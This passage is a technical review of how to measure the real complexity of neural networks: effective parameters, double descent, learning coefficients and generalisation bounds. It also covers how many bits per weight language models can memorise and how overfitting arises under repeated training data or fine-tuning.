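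Their other results show that with little data, solutions that generalise well exist but have relatively tiny volumes. Fan and colleagues trained some networks on all 60,000 MNIST images and others on only 60, then measured each network's volume by how far its weights could move while still fitting the 60 images. The networks trained on 60 images had larger volumes, but their test accuracy was about 67%, compared with about 98% for the others. As the training set grows, the volumes of the poor solutions shrink faster, until the better solutions have the largest volumes.

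Even this pattern has exceptions in modular arithmetic and in classifying points on a spiral, where training sometimes ended at solutions with smaller volumes than others that also fitted the data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many such solutions that their total volume is still large. Measuring the volume around single solutions can't confirm or rule this out.

### Why some functions take up more volume

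If most of the volume belongs to fits that predict well, that may explain why training finds them, but not why the volume is distributed that way. Valle Pérez and colleagues raised this objection in 2018 against an earlier argument from volume. Pakman and colleagues go further and call volume, as a foundational explanation, "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a fit generalises depends on the new examples used to test it, so the network and its training data alone can't determine whether good fits have a large volume.

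Simplicity bias avoids this circularity, because we can measure a function's complexity and its probability under random weights without any test data. Valle Pérez and colleagues rely on a result about a broad class of mappings, which implies that if some outputs are far more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple. The theory is incomplete, because this result doesn't prove that a network favours some functions over others. Spare units may partly explain why it does, since a function that needs few units leaves the weights of the others largely free.

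The bias also helps only when the true function is simple. Many regularities in the world probably are, but that is a property of the data, not of networks. Random weights in the threshold unit produce "always 0" just as often when the right answer for (1, 1) is 1.

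## Measures proposed to replace the parameter count

The number of weights doesn't show whether a network has learned a simple function or a complicated one. Researchers have therefore proposed dozens of other measures to replace it. A good replacement would be low for networks that predict well and high for those that overfit.

### Weights that the data determine

In the early 1990s, David MacKay proposed counting only the weights that the data determine well. Near a minimum, the training error forms a bowl with some curvature h along each of W perpendicular directions, and weight decay adds a further curvature α along all of them. MacKay's count is

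h₁/(h₁ + α) + h₂/(h₂ + α) + … + h_W/(h_W + α)

A direction in which the error curves much more steeply than α adds almost 1, and a flat direction adds nothing.

The chain y = abx has two weights, a and b. With one training example, x = 1 and t = 6, half the squared error at a = 2 and b = 3 has a curvature of 2² + 3² = 13 in one direction and 0 in the other. If α = 0.1, the effective number of parameters is 13/(13 + 0.1) ≈ 0.99, so the two weights count as about one parameter.

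As α shrinks to zero, MacKay's count becomes the number of directions with nonzero curvature. Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025), in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, calculated this number for networks that exactly reproduce another network of the same shape. For a two-layer linear network with one output, it equals the number of inputs, so a network with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units has 1,100 weights but only 10 effective ones. When the hidden units applied the error function, an S-shaped curve, every direction had some curvature, so all the weights counted. Many of the curvatures in nonlinear networks are close to zero, so a larger α gives a lower count, but the count then depends heavily on α.

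MacKay's count also can't explain double descent in linear regression, as Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) note in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. N training examples produce curvature in at most N directions, so the count stops rising when W reaches N and never falls.

### The influence of each training target

Curth and colleagues' own measure comes from an older branch of statistics. Many methods predict a weighted sum of the training targets,

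c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c_N t_N

where the coefficients c depend on the input. Statisticians call such methods smoothers. If every target contains independent noise of variance s², the noise in the prediction has variance s²(c₁² + … + c_N²). The effective number of parameters is N times the average of c₁² + … + c_N² over a chosen set of inputs. For ordinary least squares, the average over the training inputs gives exactly W.

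A method that averages the targets of the five nearest training examples gives each target a coefficient of 1/5, and the squares of these five coefficients add up to 1/5. With 100 training examples, the method has 100 × 1/5 = 20 effective parameters, although it has no weights.

A model that interpolates always has N effective parameters on its training inputs, because each prediction there is just that example's own target. Curth and colleagues therefore average over new inputs. An earlier regression example had training inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). Its prediction for a new input (x₁, x₂) is

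(x₁ − 10x₂)t₁ + 10x₂t₂

If new features are independent with variance 1, the squared coefficients average 101 and 100, which gives 2 × 201 = 402 effective parameters. Adding the irrelevant third feature, which was 1 in one example and −1 in the other, gives the model another weight but reduces the number of effective parameters to 2.0, so the model is about 200 times less sensitive to noise.

### Two ways to add parameters

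Belkin and colleagues found double descent in neural networks, in linear regression and in decision trees, which divide the inputs into regions called leaves and predict the average target in each. Curth and colleagues repeated these experiments with 10,000 MNIST images and argued that each curve joins results from two different ways of adding parameters.

A single tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples, so once the tree had reached its full size, Belkin and colleagues added parameters by averaging more trees. When Curth and colleagues varied only the number of leaves, the test error fell and then levelled off or rose, as textbooks describe, but it never rose when they varied only the number of trees. The peak in test error appeared where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.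 Boosting, which fits each new tree to the errors of the previous ones, behaved the same way.

The switch is harder to see in linear regression, where every new parameter is another feature. Curth and colleagues proved that for W > N the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to compressing the W features into N combinations without using the targets, then fitting N coefficients by ordinary least squares. Features beyond the N-th therefore improve the combinations without adding coefficients to fit. By controlling the number of combinations and the number of extra features separately, they produced curves with several peaks, and second descents in models that never interpolated.

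Plotting test error against effective parameters, measured on new inputs, folded the double descent curves back into U-shapes. This is persuasive for trees, where the experiments did change the method halfway. It is less persuasive for regression, because gradient descent from zero follows the same procedure on both sides of W = N, and the peak still appears as features are added.

The measure also captures only one source of error, the model's response to noise. For the large regressions with equally important features in the section on gradient descent, the noise term of the risk formula gives the effective number of parameters. With N = 100, this number is 100 at both W = 50 and W = 200, and 11 at W = 1,000. The minimum-norm risks at these three values of W were 0.25, 0.75 and 0.93. The model with the fewest effective parameters predicts worst because it misses most of the signal, even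 though it hardly responds to noise.

Allerbo and Schön (2026) also object, in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, that effective parameters on new inputs are practically defined through the test error, so it isn't surprising that they peak where the test error does.

### Degrees of freedom in neural networks

The smoother approach treats a model's output as a fixed weighted sum of its training targets, which a neural network's output usually is not. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* extends the approach to networks. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, measure complexity more directly. They change a training label, retrain the network, and record how far its prediction for that example moves relative to the change. The sum of these sensitivities over all the examples is the generalised degrees of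 freedom. A model that always predicts the average label scores 1, because changing one of the N labels by 1 moves the prediction for that example by 1/N.

Yes-or-no labels can't change by a small amount, so Zhou and Landsittel flip a few at a time. Their basic simulation used 200 examples and a network with three inputs, five hidden units and 26 weights. Flipping one label at a time and repeating the procedure 100 times takes 20,000 training runs. They compared the resulting estimate, the generalised degrees of freedom, with two older estimates that rely on the model's assumed probabilities for the labels. All three agreed only when the model described the data well. They consider the generalised degrees of freedom the most stable.

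Effective degrees of freedom are useful to a statistician with a small network, but they don't help much with over-parameterised ones. A network that interpolates whatever labels it receives has as many effective degrees of freedom as training examples, whether the labels are real or random.

Allerbo and Schön propose a measure that doesn't depend on N. Each input has a feature vector, which for a neural network lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Their measure is 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs. When all the vectors are parallel, the measure is 0, and changing the output for one input forces a proportional change for every other. The vectors are parallel for the chain y = abx, where each is (bx, ax), and for linear chains of any length. For a single linear unit with D independent, normally distributed inputs,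 the measure is 1 − 1/D.

The measure describes how flexible the model is, not how complicated the learned function is. A flexible model can still learn a simple function, so a high value doesn't imply overfitting.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures complexity by volume. It concerns Bayesian learning, which doesn't pick one weight setting but gives every setting a probability that falls as its training error rises. For a region of settings around a good solution, the logarithm of this probability is, up to a constant and smaller terms, minus the free energy

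N·loss + λ·log N

Here the loss is the average error per training example at the solution. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so λ, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly that volume shrinks as ε decreases.

Near an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the weights can move about √ε in each direction while the loss stays within ε of its minimum. With W directions, the volume of this region is proportional to ε^(W/2), so the exponent λ is W/2. Flat directions add nothing to the exponent, so λ can be much lower when a minimum has them.

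For the model y = abx with true function 6x, the loss is proportional to (ab − 6)², so the settings of a and b with loss below ε form a strip along the curve ab = 6. Making ε a hundred times smaller makes the strip about ten times narrower. Its area therefore scales as ε^(1/2), which gives λ = 1/2. If the data determined the two weights separately, the area would shrink a hundredfold and λ would be 1. A product of a thousand weights fitted to the same function still has λ = 1/2, the same as a single weight.

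λ also depends on the function. Baldi's squaring unit, y = w²x², has λ = 1/2 if the true function is 16x². If the true function is zero, the loss is proportional to w⁴, so w can be as large as about ε^(1/4), and λ is only 1/4.

The free energy describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 50, and another has a loss of 0.012 and λ = 20. The second, simpler solution is more probable until 0.002N exceeds 30·log N, at about 182,000 examples. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection, since Bayesian learning makes the choice without an added penalty for complexity.

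When the network can represent the true function, Watanabe's theory also predicts that averaging over the Bayesian probabilities gives an excess loss of about λ/N on new examples. The two-weight chain should therefore predict as well as a model with one weight.

We can estimate λ for the 784-1000-1000-10 network from the dimensions of its equivalence classes. If permuting and rescaling hidden units are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function, λ is about 897,000, just below W/2. For a function that needs only half the hidden units, λ is at most about 451,000, so simple functions have a large advantage. But dividing 451,000 by the 60,000 training images gives 7.5, while guessing among ten digits gives a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.3. The formula holds only when N is large enough, and 60,000 is clearly too small for this network.

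### Estimating λ in trained networks

Training rarely finds the best possible weights, so Lau and colleagues defined a local version of λ. This version measures volume only within a small ball around a local minimum, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes how to estimate the local learning coefficient in transformers, the networks behind most language models. The method runs gradient descent with added random noise from the trained weights, while a penalty keeps the weights near their starting point. It then multiplies the average rise in loss by N, the number of training examples, and by a factor that sets the strength of the noise. Where the loss is shaped like an ordinary bowl, each curved direction adds 1/2 to the result and each flat direction adds 0, as the definition requires.

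Exact values are much harder to find. A formula exists for well-behaved points, but *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it can be far from the known values at singular points, where the set of perfect fits crosses itself or has a corner. The paper proves upper limits on the coefficient at those points.

Researchers have estimated λ in Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and in a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores other models' answers. In small transformers, changes in the estimate mark stages of learning. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), earlier work on large models had no standard for how far the random steps should move the weights, and had not separated λ from the Fisher information, an older measure of how much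 each weight matters. These estimates are therefore better evidence about how a network changes during training than about its test error.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Measures based on bounds have the advantage of a guarantee on test error. A PAC-Bayes bound starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weight settings chosen before seeing the data. Training produces a second distribution, and the bound depends on how far this second distribution is from the prior, divided by the number of training examples, N.

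Dziugaite and Roy trained networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They replaced each trained weight with a normal distribution and adjusted the centres and widths to make the bound on test error as low as possible. For a network with 600 hidden units, about 471,000 weights and 55,000 training images, the bound was 16.1% and the test error was 3.4%. The distance from the prior was about 7,400 bits, or about one bit for every 63 weights. With random labels, which can't be predicted, the bound exceeded 100%, as expected.

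The guarantee covers only a noisy version of the original network, which draws new weights from the normal distributions for each prediction.

### Guarantees from compression

A short description of a network also gives a guarantee. If a code fixed in advance can describe the trained network in K bits, we can assign that network a prior probability of 2^(−K) and use the formula from the previous section. A network that fits all N training examples then has an error rate of at most

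(K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N

with confidence 1 − δ. For 60,000 MNIST images and 99% confidence, an error of at most 10% requires a description of about 8,650 bits. The 784-1000-1000-10 network would have to compress to one bit for every 208 weights. Storing each weight in four bits, which is already aggressive, takes 7.2 million bits and gives a useless bound.

Better compression has produced meaningful error bounds for large image classifiers. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), a 2022 method guarantees that the MobileViT network has an error of at most 40.9% on ImageNet, compared with 99.9% for guessing. The paper criticizes such methods because they have to compress the model to get a good bound, so the guarantee applies to the compressed model rather than the original.

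*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) proved an upper bound of about 12 bits per token on the loss, compared with 15.6 for guessing at random among the roughly 50,000 possible tokens. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) studied models trained on roughly 20 tokens per weight, the best balance of size and data.

The strongest bounds now come from *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model by how it learned instead of listing its weights. A student model generates possible training texts from a shared random seed, and a teacher model picks one for the student to learn from. Anyone with the seed can regenerate the texts, so the description only has to record the teacher's choices. Each choice takes almost no bits to record when student and teacher agree closely, because almost any text will do.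 The more they disagree, the more texts the student has to generate and the more bits each choice takes.

For language models with the best balance of size and data, the total description length is about one bit per weight. At 20 tokens per weight, that is 0.05 bits per training token, compared with 0.2 for four-bit storage. The resulting bound is tighter than one that assumes four-bit storage causes no errors, and it improves as the models grow. Qiu and colleagues also found that among models with equal loss, larger ones have shorter descriptions, so more weights can mean less complexity by this measure. The bound applies to the student, which closely follows the teacher but is a different model.

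For a model trained further by reinforcement learning, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes only the change in the weights, because the earlier model is already available.

### An objection to uniform convergence

Many bounds, including those based on the VC dimension, rely on uniform convergence. They limit the gap between the error on a sample and the error on new data for every function in a class at once. Shrinking the class to the functions that training finds can tighten the bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that even then it may be too loose to explain generalisation.

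A simplified version of their example has labels of +1 or −1. One feature is 0.1 times the label, and 10,000 others are noise, each with variance 0.0002. If the weights start at zero, one step of gradient descent on 100 examples makes them proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a new example, the useful feature contributes 1 in the correct direction and the noise typically contributes about 0.2 in either direction, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

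Reversing the sign of every noise feature in the training set produces a set exactly as probable as the original. But the classifier has partly memorised the original noise, so the noise features now contribute about −2 on each example. The total is about −1, and the classifier gets all 100 examples wrong. A uniform bound has to cover this combination of classifier and sample, so its upper limit on the gap can't be much below 100 percentage points, even though the true test error is almost zero.

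Compression avoids the problem here by changing the classifier. The useful weight is 10 and the noise weights are typically about 0.14, so setting every weight smaller than 1 to zero leaves only the useful weight. The compressed classifier then gets the altered set right as well. This suggests that compressed networks will have better guarantees, but that those guarantees may not transfer to the original networks.

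Nagarajan and Kolter also found that, in practice, some of the best bounds grow with the training set while the actual error shrinks, as Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues report in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020).

### Large comparisons

A bound can be far too high and still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this for more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main set contained 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings, such as depth, width and batch size, with three choices per setting. They trained every network to the same low loss, then checked whether each measure ranked the networks by the gap between test and training error.

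Each score in the table is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The last column averages over groups of networks that differ in only one setting, which makes it harder for a measure to score well by tracking depth alone.

| Measure | All networks | One setting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
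| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Bound from the layers' largest singular values | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness, relative to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The number of weights, W, predicts the generalisation gap in the wrong direction. When only depth changed, the network with more weights had the smaller gap in about 95% of pairs. The path norm, which adds up the contributions of all routes from input to output, predicted the gap fairly well, but the plain size of the weights did not. The best measure in the table was sharpness, which is high when a change to the weights that is small relative to their size can push the training error above 10%. Its score of 0.52 means it ranked about three quarters of the pairs correctly.

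*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) cites scores of 0.36 and 0.40 as evidence that two measures combining sharpness with the size of the weights have limited explanatory power.

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging, because a theory that explains generalisation shouldn't fail completely under some conditions. They tested 24 measures on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs. For every measure, they found at least one change of settings where it was always wrong about whether generalisation would improve or worsen. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but none reliably predicted the effect of depth or width.

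The result for width partly reflects how little there was to predict, because adding weights to networks that already had far more than they needed made almost no difference to test error. Of 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths, only 328 showed a difference in test error larger than the random variation between runs.

### The Riemannian dimension

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a measure based on the inputs each layer receives. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. If the inputs it receives from the data vary noticeably in only 12 directions, most of those weights make little difference. The measure assigns such a layer a value of (4,096 + 4,096) × 12 ≈ 98,000, leaving out logarithmic factors. Li and Xu call the sum over all layers the Riemannian dimension. They bound the gap between test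 and training loss by roughly the square root of the ratio of this dimension to N.

They measured it in fully connected networks of different widths on MNIST and in ResNets of different depths on CIFAR-10. The table shows the smallest and largest network of each type.

| Network | W | VC dimension | Riemannian dimension | Test minus training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 930 million | 64 million | 2.1% |
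| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 21 billion | 48 million | 2.1% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 67 million | 8.8 million | 7.5% |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 2.7 billion | 2.6 million | 5.8% |

The Riemannian dimension falls as the networks grow, apart from a rise between ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. Li and Xu's description of it as about a thousand times smaller than the VC dimension holds only for ResNet-110. For ResNet-20 it is about eight times smaller. It is larger than W in every network except the widest one on MNIST. Dividing it by N and taking the square root gives about 28 for that network and 7 for ResNet-110. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is useless unless the omitted constants are very small.

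The Riemannian dimension predicts the generalisation gap better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it ranks 13 of the 15 pairs of ResNets correctly. But the parameter count W ranks 14 correctly if we assume that more weights mean a smaller gap, so an experiment that varies only depth can't show that the Riemannian dimension explains anything. On MNIST, the Riemannian dimension falls steadily as width increases, while the gap moves up and down between 1.6% and 2.2%.

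The calculation also involves approximations. Li and Xu treat the ResNets as fully connected and use a rough estimate of how strongly later layers amplify changes. Computing the bound from training data alone requires a condition on the features that they leave as an open problem. They also choose a threshold for each network and ignore variations smaller than it. In ResNet-110, most of the layers they list have an effective dimension of zero, even though those layers carry information about the images. Some of the fall with depth may therefore come from using higher thresholds for the deeper networks.

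### Before and after training

Anyone can calculate W, the VC dimension and the functional dimension from the architecture before training. For linear regression and nearest neighbours, the effective number of parameters depends on the inputs but not the targets, so it is also available before training.

MacKay's count, the local λ, the path norm, sharpness and the Riemannian dimension all require trained weights. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds usually do too, and requential coding must track the whole training run. Once the network is trained, held-out data give a far better estimate of test error than these measures do. With 10,000 test images and an error rate of 2%, the uncertainty in that estimate is about 0.3 percentage points. The measures are worth computing mainly if they explain the error or can guide training. Li and Xu suggest using their measure as a penalty during training.

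Zhang and Louis argue in *Position* that many measures of trained networks can also be unstable, changing substantially after small changes to training that barely affect test error. For example, adjusting the learning rate can make the path norm fall rather than rise as the amount of data grows. One of the more stable PAC-Bayes measures did not reflect differences in the data's complexity at all.

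They found that a different PAC-Bayes bound, the one Valle Pérez and colleagues used, does reflect those differences. It is based on how likely random weights are to fit the training labels, and computing it requires no training.

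## How much language models store per weight

Compression bounds depend on how many bits it takes to describe a trained network. For language models, researchers have also measured how many bits of information a model stores about its training data. The largest total they find is the model's storage capacity. It grows roughly in proportion to W, so we can check whether a model has enough weights to memorise its training data.

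### Counting bits in random strings

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Arithmetic coding, a compression method, uses these probabilities to encode a token with probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1024 takes ten. A model therefore compresses any text that it predicts well. But good predictions can come from a general rule as well as from memory. For example, a model may correctly complete a sum it has never seen.

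In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings so that there were no general rules to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn independently from 2,048 equally likely ones, so it carried 64 × log₂ 2048 = 704 bits. No rule can shorten such a string, and no string helps to predict another. If a trained model encodes one of its training strings in 100 bits, the other 604 must be stored in its weights.

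Transformers with roughly 100,000 to 20 million weights were trained on datasets of increasing size. They stored small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size the amount they stored stopped rising. A model with 3.7 million weights levelled off at 13 million bits, or about 18,500 strings. Across all the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight, or one random token for every three weights.

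These models used 16 bits of memory for each weight. Using 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra memory stored nothing about the data. Capacity varied more with the shape of the network, from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per weight among the 16-bit models.

All these figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. In the construction by Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, precisely chosen weights store about 7.6 bits each.

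### Why other estimates are lower

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored facts instead of strings. They invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun, which together carry about 48 bits. They then trained models on biographies that stated these facts in varying words. The models stored about 2 bits per weight, or one person's details for every 24 weights, when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit per weight when each appeared 100 times.

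Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits probably comes from the amount of training. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 strings, so each string in a dataset of 18,500 was used about 110,000 times. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the same method to a pretrained model, training all 2.2 million of its weights. The model stored 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000.

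They also measured storage in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model and trained. Adapters with about 37,000 weights stored 3.06 bits per weight when attached to the layers that process each token separately, but 2.03 when attached to the attention layers. An adapter on a frozen network of random weights stored 0.71 bits per weight, because the frozen output layer couldn't give any token a probability above about 2%. Adding one trainable weight that scaled the outputs raised this to 3.23. The number of bits stored per weight therefore depends on what the weights are connected to.

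How much a model stores about a subject also depends on the rest of its training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of useless text with every token of biography, models that saw each fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much about the people as they did without the useless text. Putting a special token at the start of every biography raised this to half as much. Rounding the weights of trained models to 8 bits did not reduce their capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

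Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could recall all of N random facts. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". They tuned the training settings extensively and presented each fact up to 40,000 times. The network's width (how many numbers represent each token) had to grow only with the logarithm of N. A width of 19 was enough for 49,920 facts.

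This is far better than a fixed number of bits per weight only if we leave out the embedding table. At that width, the attention and other processing layers have 4,617 weights, while the facts carry about 700,000 bits. That would be 152 bits per weight, which a 32-bit number can't hold, so most of the information must be in the table. It lists 19 numbers for each of the 16,643 subjects, objects and relations, and it grows with the number of facts. Counting the table as well gives about 2.2 bits per weight. The figure stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 for the six largest datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate.

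Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives the lowest estimate, 0.785 bits per weight. They measured it by training transformers with about 5,500 to 21,000 weights on random labels, using dropout and strong weight decay. Arpit and colleagues had found that dropout slows the fitting of random labels, but Song and Ye don't say how much these settings lowered their estimate.

### From random strings to text

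A language model can compress ordinary text partly because it knows the language. Morris and colleagues separated this from memorisation by comparing the model with a reference model trained on much more text. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the model being tested needs 150, they count 50 bits as memorised. This count depends on the reference model, and a better one would lower it.

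As Morris and colleagues added training text, the total memorised first rose and then fell. The error on new text also peaked as the training data approached the model's capacity, and dropped once the data exceeded it. This is double descent with W held fixed and N varied. The capacity measured on random strings indicated where the peak would fall on text, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues' measure could not locate the peak in advance. Morris and colleagues suggest, as one theory, that a model without room to memorise every passage has to rely on patterns that passages share.

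They also checked whether models could complete passages from their training data. With enough text, and with duplicates removed, the models completed training passages no more often than new ones. As the training data grew, it also became harder to tell from a model's error whether a passage had been in that data. On a test of this kind, where guessing scores 0.5, the score for a model with 1.56 billion weights was 0.96 with 19 million training examples and 0.55 with 171 million.

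### Networks that generalise without filling their capacity

If networks generalise only when they run out of room to memorise, a network with spare room should memorise first. Song and Ye tested this by studying grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. They trained transformers on division modulo a prime number. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They used half of all possible problems for training and the other half for testing.

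For p = 107 there are 5,671 training problems, and memorising their answers would take about 38,000 bits, or about 49,000 weights at 0.785 bits per weight. Song and Ye trained ten networks with about 137,000 weights each, nearly three times as many as memorising would need, and at least one still generalised with no delay.

They explain this by comparing two speeds. On random data of the same size in bits, the number of passes needed to memorise was about

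12 · e^(11.1f)

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. This gives about 3,100 passes when f is one half and 37 when f is one tenth. Larger networks also learned the rule for division faster, but the time fell less steeply. In a small network the rule therefore comes first, and in a large one memorisation comes first and the rule follows later. Across ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which all ten runs began to show a delay, although it was typically 48% too high.

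The smaller networks had the capacity to memorise but learned the rule first, while the larger ones learned it after memorising. These results don't fit a simple account in which networks memorise until they reach capacity and only then generalise. More weights changed the order and timing, but nearly every large network still learned to divide.

### Eight billion weights and 15 trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues mention a 2024 model with 8 billion weights that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token. Even if perfect knowledge of language left only one bit of uncertainty per token, the text would contain more than 500 times as much information as the model could store.

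The model was trained on 1,875 tokens per weight. If each token counts as a training example, that is far more than the rule of fifty examples per weight requires. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so counting tokens overstates the number of independent examples. But if each document had 1,000 tokens, 15 trillion tokens would still make 15 billion documents, nearly two per weight. In pretraining, therefore, this model did not have more weights than examples.

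The limit applies to the training data as a whole, so the model can still store particular passages word for word, especially ones that occur many times. A capacity of 3.6 gigabytes would hold a great many of them.

### Repeated passes over limited text

Language models can still overfit when training text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on the number of passes. A model with 300 million weights began to overfit after too many passes. Even when the number of passes and the step size were tuned for each model, one with 600 million weights had a lower error on new text than one with 1.4 billion.

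The largest model had seven weights per training token. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 25 bits per training token, while the best models needed about five bits to encode each token of new text. It could therefore store the training set several times over.

Stronger weight decay removed the larger models' disadvantage. The usual setting is 0.1, but the two largest models did best with 3.2. When weight decay, step size and number of passes were tuned together, the error fell steadily as models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion weights. This agrees with the linear regressions of Advani and colleagues, in which the best weight decay removes the peak at W = N.

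Averaging models helped even more. Kim and colleagues estimated that the loss of a single model would approach 3.43 as W grew without limit, while averaging more and more 300-million-weight models would bring the loss towards 3.34. Averaging just three of them gave a loss below 3.43. Training each model with more passes and less weight decay, so that it overfit somewhat more, lowered the estimated limit of the average to 3.27. Baldi's remark about averaging many small models applies here, since the three models together have 900 million weights for 200 million tokens.

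Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the cost of repetition in hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion weights. They trained them on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens for up to 16 passes. In their simplest formula, repetition adds

P · R · W/N

to the loss, where R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of different tokens, and P is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling the weights or halving the text doubles the penalty. More detailed versions of the formula fitted better and had the penalty rising faster than in proportion to R and to W/N. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%.

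The ratio of weights to examples thus predicts real harm from overfitting, as the old rule would suggest, but a smaller model isn't necessarily better. Lovelace and colleagues used their most detailed formula to choose a model for 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing. It gave 2.2 billion weights and three passes through the data, while an older formula that ignores overfitting gave 700 million weights and ten passes. When they trained both, the larger model had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7 on new text, against 20.4 for the smaller one. The larger model had more than four weights per token, but its size hurt less than the extra passes would have.

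In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), a model with 153 million weights made repeated passes over a billion tokens and did best with smaller batches than usual, probably because the noise from small batches limits overfitting. The ratio W/N at which overfitting begins also isn't fixed in every field. In particle physics, *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) reports that the size of the smallest model that overfits grows as about N^0.47, so a hundred times as much data raises that size only about ninefold.

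### Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, so W can be millions of times larger than N. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. They fixed the number of training steps at 51,200 and varied how many different examples those steps covered. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. The number in each model's name is roughly how many billion weights it has.

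| Examples | Passes | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

When trained on 400 examples, Olmo3-7B had more than 17 million weights per example. It predicted almost every token of its training solutions correctly, yet it scored more than twice as high as it did after one pass over 51,200 examples.

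Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the test. With more passes, the model's error on new worked solutions rose substantially, but its answers to new problems improved. One reason is that it finished only 24% of its answers before reaching the length limit after a single pass, and 89% after 32 passes. Fine-tuning on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may draw out abilities from pretraining instead of teaching new ones, but they don't claim to have found the cause.

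The two Qwen models did get worse beyond a certain point, but the smaller one declined earlier and more sharply, which is the opposite of what the old rule predicts. In this table, more passes also mean fewer examples, so we can't tell from it whether repetition or lack of variety caused the decline. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open question whether exact fits can be harmless in language modelling, as they can be in regression.

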